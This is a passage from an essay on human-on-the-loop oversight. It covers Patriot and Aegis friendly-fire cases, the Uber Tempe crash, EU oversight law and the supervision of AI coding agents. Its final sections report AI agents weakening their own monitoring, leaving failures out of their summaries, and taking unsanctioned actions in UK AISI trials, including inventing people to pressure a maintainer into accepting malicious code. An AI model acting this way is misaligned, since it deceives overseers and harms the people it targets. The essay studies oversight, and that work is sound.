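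After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before each shot. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker, found no missile, and hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

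The new safeguard had changed the effect of the order "ready". In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless someone stops it, provided its launchers are ready. Keeping the launchers on standby prevents it from firing, but once someone orders them to "ready", it can fire without further approval. The officer thought the order would make Patriot ready to fire but leave it waiting for approval, a state that did not exist. Someone could still have aborted the missile in flight, but only by realising within seconds that an unintended launch was under way.

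John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and was not surprised. He traces the trouble to the automatic mode, whose logic came from Safeguard, an early system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been hostile. Patriot operates in lower, crowded airspace where friendly aircraft also fly, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. Early studies advised against using it to engage aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to.

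In the 1991 Gulf War, ballistic missiles arrived too fast for manual engagement, so crews switched to automatic, and the Army was very pleased with the results. A general has described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley says that the Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less, mostly in rote drills. He warned about this in a 1992 paper, and a technical specialist on the Army's later inquiry told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003.

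Hawley was defending his own earlier advice, but others reached similar conclusions. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported on an Army briefing that recommended manual operation and acknowledged that past exercises had already shown identification to be unreliable. SpaceNews reported that a Pentagon advisory panel found that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had more say in choosing targets.

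The Army has since added checks on engagement decisions and now teaches crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still not much longer, that the Army continued to reassign people before they became proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in operational tests. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if it is officially described as supervised.

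Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. The two systems offer nearly the same range of settings, from manual identification to automatic firing. Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default. The Navy has several qualified sailors work on identifying each aircraft, even when Aegis could do it alone, and warns in its training manuals that identification equipment fails. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's rules and training can create or reduce automation bias even when the technology is much the same.

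That is persuasive about bias but less so about safety. The Navy's more sceptical approach did not prevent the Vincennes disaster, which killed almost a hundred times as many people as the two Patriot errors. It also did not prevent friendly fire in December 2024, when another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, according to Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Both crew members ejected safely.

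### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. This was a simple case of human-on-the-loop supervision.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next few seconds the software classified her as a vehicle, as an unknown object and as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path.

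Uber's software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber, worried about false alarms, had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking. The car did not sound an alert or begin to slow down until the pause ended, when it was too late to stop in time. Vasquez had 0.2 seconds' warning, during which the car covered about four metres. Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. In simulations by Volvo, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

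An attentive driver would not have needed the alert. The car was doing about 44 miles per hour, or 20 metres per second. Firm braking at 7 metres per second squared stops it in about

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 29 \text{ metres},$$

so the driver had to brake by the time Herzberg was about 1.4 seconds away. A driver who saw her when the radar did would have had around 4.2 seconds to notice, understand, decide and move a foot to the brake. The NTSB likewise concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez was looking down for most of the last six seconds. Her phone was streaming a television show, though her lawyers said that she was only listening to it.

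The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. A camera in the car filmed the driver, but managers rarely looked at the footage.

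### Watching the watcher

Carmakers face the same problem with systems that steer and brake while the driver supervises. They use driver monitoring to keep the driver attentive. Older versions sense small movements of the steering wheel, which show that a hand is on it but not where the driver is looking. Newer ones track the driver's head or eyes with a camera. If the driver looks away for too long, the car warns them, then warns them more insistently, and may finally slow down or lock the driver out of the feature.

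In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, tested the safeguards on 14 partly automated driving systems and rated one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. Kahn and colleagues report that US regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot apparently played a part, and concluded that its design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Tesla responded in December 2023 with a software update for two million cars that added more prominent alerts and suspended drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Four months later, regulators began investigating the update.

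*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Trent Victor and colleagues, shows that drivers can crash even when monitoring keeps their attention on the road. In the study, 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour, with reminders to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The car then failed to react to a stationary object ahead. Twenty-one people hit the object although they were looking at it. They had expected the car to deal with it. Monitoring of this kind would probably have caught Vasquez, but it would not have helped these drivers, who were already watching the road.

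Robotaxi companies are moving away from this kind of supervisor. Tesla started its service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car, and in January 2026 began offering some rides without one. Waymo's cars carry passengers with no employee on board. In ambiguous situations, such as a blocked lane, the car can send a query to a remote assistant, who suggests what to do but does not steer. Waymo said in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43.

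Waymo's assistants answer questions sent by the cars. They are not supposed to watch 43 cars at once, which nobody could do. If the software doesn't detect that the car is making a mistake, it sends no question, so for a hazard like the one in Tempe the human is out of the loop and safety depends on the software.

### Who took the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. The operator absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, but this protects the technology and its makers rather than the person at the controls. One of her examples is Air France 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice disrupted its speed readings and the autopilot switched off. The pilots then stalled the aircraft, and much of the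 coverage focused on their mistakes. They had faced a confusing emergency after years in which automation gave them little practice at flying by hand.

The punishment in Tempe followed the crumple zone pattern. A county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019. The following year a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Only she got a criminal record, although Uber's engineers had chosen the one-second pause and its managers had removed the second person. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, Arizona's governor suspended its testing, and the NTSB criticised it severely in public. But Vasquez had more control than the idea of a crumple zone implies, because she had a brake pedal and about four seconds to use it.

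The Patriot crews had little real control, but nobody punished them. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence in the Tornado case and that nobody faced charges or discipline. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at battalion headquarters because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight. But the military command responsible for the war said no disciplinary action was warranted, according to Ricks's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the crews responsible.

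The sailors on the Vincennes were blamed but escaped punishment. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the Navy had feared for the reputation of Aegis until leaked findings put the fault on the sailors. The tapes support those findings, since the radar data were right, so the case only partly resembles a crumple zone. Aegis shared some of the fault because its screens hid the most important number, and Crowe himself asked for better displays. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser, but the secretary of defense had it withdrawn. Crowe held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit for his period in command.

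Elish's idea therefore describes the public story after an accident better than it predicts who will be punished. The military protected people who fired in what they believed was self-defence, while Vasquez, a civilian test driver, had no such institution to protect her. But protecting operators also meant that no one was held to account for the 290 deaths on Flight 655. Human Rights Watch worried that nobody would answer for wrongful deaths caused by autonomous weapons, but this had already happened with a weapon that required a person to turn the firing key.

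There is also a good case for blaming some supervisors. A lifeguard who spends the shift on the phone is responsible if a swimmer drowns, even if the pool should have hired a second guard. Vigilance research gives us reason to excuse people who try to stay alert and fail, but not people who stop trying. Blame may also reduce errors, since Skitka's group found that people made fewer of them when they had to justify their performance.

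This argument holds only where the job was possible and the supervisor knew what it required. It applies fairly well to Vasquez, because Uber's rules banned phone use while driving and an ordinary driver could have handled the hazard. It doesn't apply to the officer who ordered the launchers brought to ready, because he was paying attention and the system did something he hadn't asked for. Holding Vasquez responsible also doesn't clear Uber. The company knew that its software could not be trusted to brake in an emergency, relied on one person's attention instead, and had a camera that could have shown whether that person was paying attention.

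## Does the arrangement work for AI systems?

European law on automated decisions grew out of worries that computers might judge loan and job applicants with nobody checking the results. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive gave people the right not to be subject to decisions that seriously affect them and rest solely on automated processing of data about, say, their creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. In 1992, seven years before Skitka's flight simulator experiment, the European Commission gave a fair description of automation bias when explaining its proposal for the directive. It warned that a human decision-maker may give a computer's output too much weight because it seems so objective.

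The weak point was the word "solely", since a bank could try to escape the rule by having a clerk sign each refusal. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, kept the word. Its Article 22 permits solely automated decisions when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. The machine therefore decides first, and a human might not look at the case unless someone complains. In 2018 Europe's data protection authorities advised that a human's involvement counts only if that human has the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice went further and ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly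 on it.

An expert group appointed by the European Commission used the term "human-on-the-loop" in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). The group thought that having a human in the loop for every decision was often neither possible nor desirable. It defined human-on-the-loop as people being able to intervene while designing a system and to monitor it in operation. This is looser than the military usage because it doesn't mention a veto. The group also wrote that the less oversight people can exercise, the more testing a system needs, which is close to Cummings's case for certifying weapons.

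### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 made these ideas a design requirement. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a "high-risk" system effectively while it is in use. This covers systems such as those that sort job applicants, score borrowers or act as safety components in certain products. The Act exempts military systems. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. The overseer must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

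The company that develops the system must build in oversight measures where technically feasible and identify others for its customers to put in place. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Most of these requirements can be met with a human either in the loop or on it. The rule is stricter for identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

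None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Even then, Article 14 will require a stop button, but it does not specify how much time the overseer needs to use it or what share of errors they should catch.

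Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people cannot provide the oversight they require. People defer to bad advice, and when they do override an algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases. The policies also do harm, because they let an agency defend a flawed system by pointing to its human supervisor, who becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame if the system fails. Green would instead require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to democratic review.

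Article 14's clause on automation bias looks vulnerable to this objection, since explaining the bias to people only partly helped in Skitka's experiment.

One reply is that employers can design the supervisor's job better and test whether it works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) lists what a supervisor needs: power over the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and the right intentions. Employers can influence each of these. They can also plant known errors and count how many the supervisor catches, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests.

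Green and his critics disagree less than they seem to, since testing overseers with planted errors would produce the kind of evidence he asks for. They still differ over systems whose oversight nobody has tested. Green would keep such systems out of use, while Article 14, which sets no minimum rate for catching errors, seems to allow them.

### From approving steps to interrupting them

Few AI agents that write software will fall under Article 14, because ordinary programming isn't on the high-risk list. The agents' makers and users have decided for themselves how to supervise them, and have moved quickly from human in the loop to human on the loop.

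Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns (continuous stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 percent for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

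That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is small, as The Decoder pointed out, and not all interruptions are supervision. About a third supplied missing information or corrections, and 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Above all, nobody knows how many turns needed an interruption, so stopping nine in a hundred could be excellent if ten went wrong or poor if fifty did.

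A typical turn lasted only 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Mackworth's watchers could not keep up their performance for that long. Not all users try to keep watching. One student told researchers about scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. A user who does this can still stop the agent in principle, as Rafaela Vasquez could have stopped the car in Tempe.

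In August 2026 Anthropic stopped using step-by-step approval as the default for most subscribers. An automated checker now reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the reason was that users were approving 97 percent of requests, many apparently by reflex. They rejected whole plans far more often, 39 percent of the time.

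The company also paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent, and partway through the experiment it replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The automated checker blocked 937 (89 percent) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

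Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so an engineer guarding a live database would probably do better than they did. These limitations are less likely to explain how little the testers added to the checker. They caught six of the 116 commands it let through. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 89.6 percent instead of the checker's 89.0 percent. The testers and the checker mostly missed the same commands, so a second review helped much less than it would have if their mistakes were independent.

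The checker returns the job to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The jobs it returns are likely to be the difficult ones, which is the division of labour Bainbridge warned about. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves.

OpenAI has made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex, for similar reasons. The company found that a sizable minority of its internal users had pre-approved every command beginning with the word "python", and such commands can do almost anything. A second agent now grades Codex's requests to act outside its restricted environment.

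### One harmful action in a thousand

Reviewers also face a problem of arithmetic, however careful they are. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which one is harmful. A reviewer catches 90 percent of harmful actions and wrongly stops 5 percent of harmless ones. On average the reviewer stops

$$0.05 \times 999 \approx 50 \text{ harmless actions} \quad \text{and} \quad 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9 \text{ harmful ones.}$$

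So the reviewer stops about 50 harmless actions and at most one harmful one. A reviewer who is wrong that often will soon become reluctant to stop anything. For even half of the stops to be right, the reviewer could stop only about one in 1,100 harmless actions.

Fifty needless stops may still be worth it if each is cheap. If a needless stop costs $c$ and the harmful action would cost $H$, the stops pay for themselves when

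$$0.9H > 50c, \quad \text{that is,} \quad H > 56c.$$

If each needless stop wastes a minute, a reviewer should therefore save more time than they waste when the harmful action would destroy over an hour's work. This leaves out the time spent reviewing. Reviewing 1,000 actions at ten seconds each takes nearly three hours, during which the agent either waits or carries on unchecked.

The 90 percent figure is generous. If a reviewer rejected 3 percent of requests, as Claude Code users do, and caught dangerous ones as rarely as the paid testers did, they would reject 30 of 1,000 actions. The chance that the harmful action was among those 30 would be about one in seven.

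### Judging finished work

Supervisors who don't follow each step can still check the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this. Thirty-six people each used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent wrote correct code on two of them. On another two, its code failed an automatic check, and a comment exposed the fault. On the last two, its code passed the check but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had warned all participants that the check covered only basic functions.

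Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39 percent. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but often not the kind needed to find the defect. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of these they did not recognize the problem.

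Beginners in Python fixed 17 percent of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Suspicion after a visible failure also helped, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the evidence is weak, but the result resembles the complacency that Parasuraman's group found.

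Two-thirds of the agent's solutions were faulty, a far higher share than most supervisors see, which should have kept people alert. But the tasks were artificial, and the success rate ranged from 8 percent on one to 75 percent on another, so 39 percent shouldn't be taken as a general figure for human review. The participants also judged finished code, whereas someone watching an agent work might catch a mistake while it is small, or might have too little information to recognize it.

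Mitchell and colleagues expect people to get worse at supervising AI systems. Bainbridge argued that people who hand over their work lose the skills they need to check it, and Mitchell and colleagues extend this argument to AI agents. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on signs of user approval, so if tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may produce more output like that, which users would scrutinise even less.

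The evidence for this argument is scattered, and nobody has yet demonstrated the whole loop. The Python results support one part of it, that reviewers need skill. They don't show that agents erode that skill, although one person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed complained of getting "rusty". Settling the matter would require a study that follows the same reviewers for months.

Some remedies don't depend on the answer. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's, look at related changes together, rotate between tasks and regularly work without AI. They concede that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems that make them think harder.

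### Agents compared with weapons and cars

A Patriot operator may struggle to decide within a minute whether a blip is a missile or an aircraft, but the question is clear. The supervisor of an AI agent may have to decide whether several thousand lines of code do what a customer wanted, when the customer may not have said exactly what that was. An agent's steps can also each look harmless even when together they cause harm. OpenAI has concluded that monitoring single actions is no longer enough for models that work for hours, days or weeks.

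Agents are also easy to copy, so one person can start far more than they can follow. The fan-out formula is little help here because it depends on how long each agent can work acceptably alone, which nobody knows until someone has checked the work.

Supervisors of older machines could usually rely on their instruments. On the Vincennes, the radar data were correct regardless of what the crew believed. But an AI agent often writes the summary its supervisor uses to judge it, and it can leave out its failures. Some OpenAI agents have even weakened their own monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

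In other ways agents are easier to supervise, because many of their actions can be delayed or undone, unlike a missile launch. A company can make an agent work on a copy of its files, log every command, hold outgoing emails for ten minutes and restore what the agent deletes. Each measure gives a supervisor more time to step in, sometimes days instead of seconds. Anthropic estimated, using its own model and limited context, that only 0.8 percent of nearly a million agent actions were irreversible. That is still nearly 8,000 actions, but at the same rate a person in the thousand-action example would have to approve only eight in advance, few enough to review carefully. Someone would have to recognise those eight beforehand, which isn't always easy. Publishing a file, for example, may look reversible because an engineer can delete it, but strangers may already have made copies.

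### Stopping agents in 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran 122 trials in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the trials took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

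The maintainer was in the loop rather than on it, so this doesn't count as a success for human-on-the-loop supervision. The malicious change needed approval and would not have taken effect if the maintainer had ignored it. AISI's own staff were on the loop, and they were much worse at noticing the problem. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and staff had no monitoring designed to watch the trials as they ran. On 28 July a general security monitor flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every trial within an hour of the alert.

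AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance. It also cautioned that its own set-up had contributed, since faulty instructions in some trials led the agent to treat the challenge as having no legitimate solution. AISI is now tightening internet access and adding monitoring that can flag or block an action as it happens.

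OpenAI has also worked on how quickly an agent can be stopped. Its *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that tracks the models running on its research computers and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, mentions an earlier alert that had failed to trigger the expected stop. If Control Room itself breaks down, the models stop as well, which is a safer default than that of a drone that keeps attacking when its radio link drops.

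The 35 seconds begin when someone or something decides to intervene, so they cover only the last of the supervisor's four steps. They are also long enough for a thousand agents that each act every five seconds to take 7,000 more actions, and halting a model does not recall an email it has sent. At AISI, nobody noticed anything wrong for three days, and a halt this fast would then have saved at most an hour.
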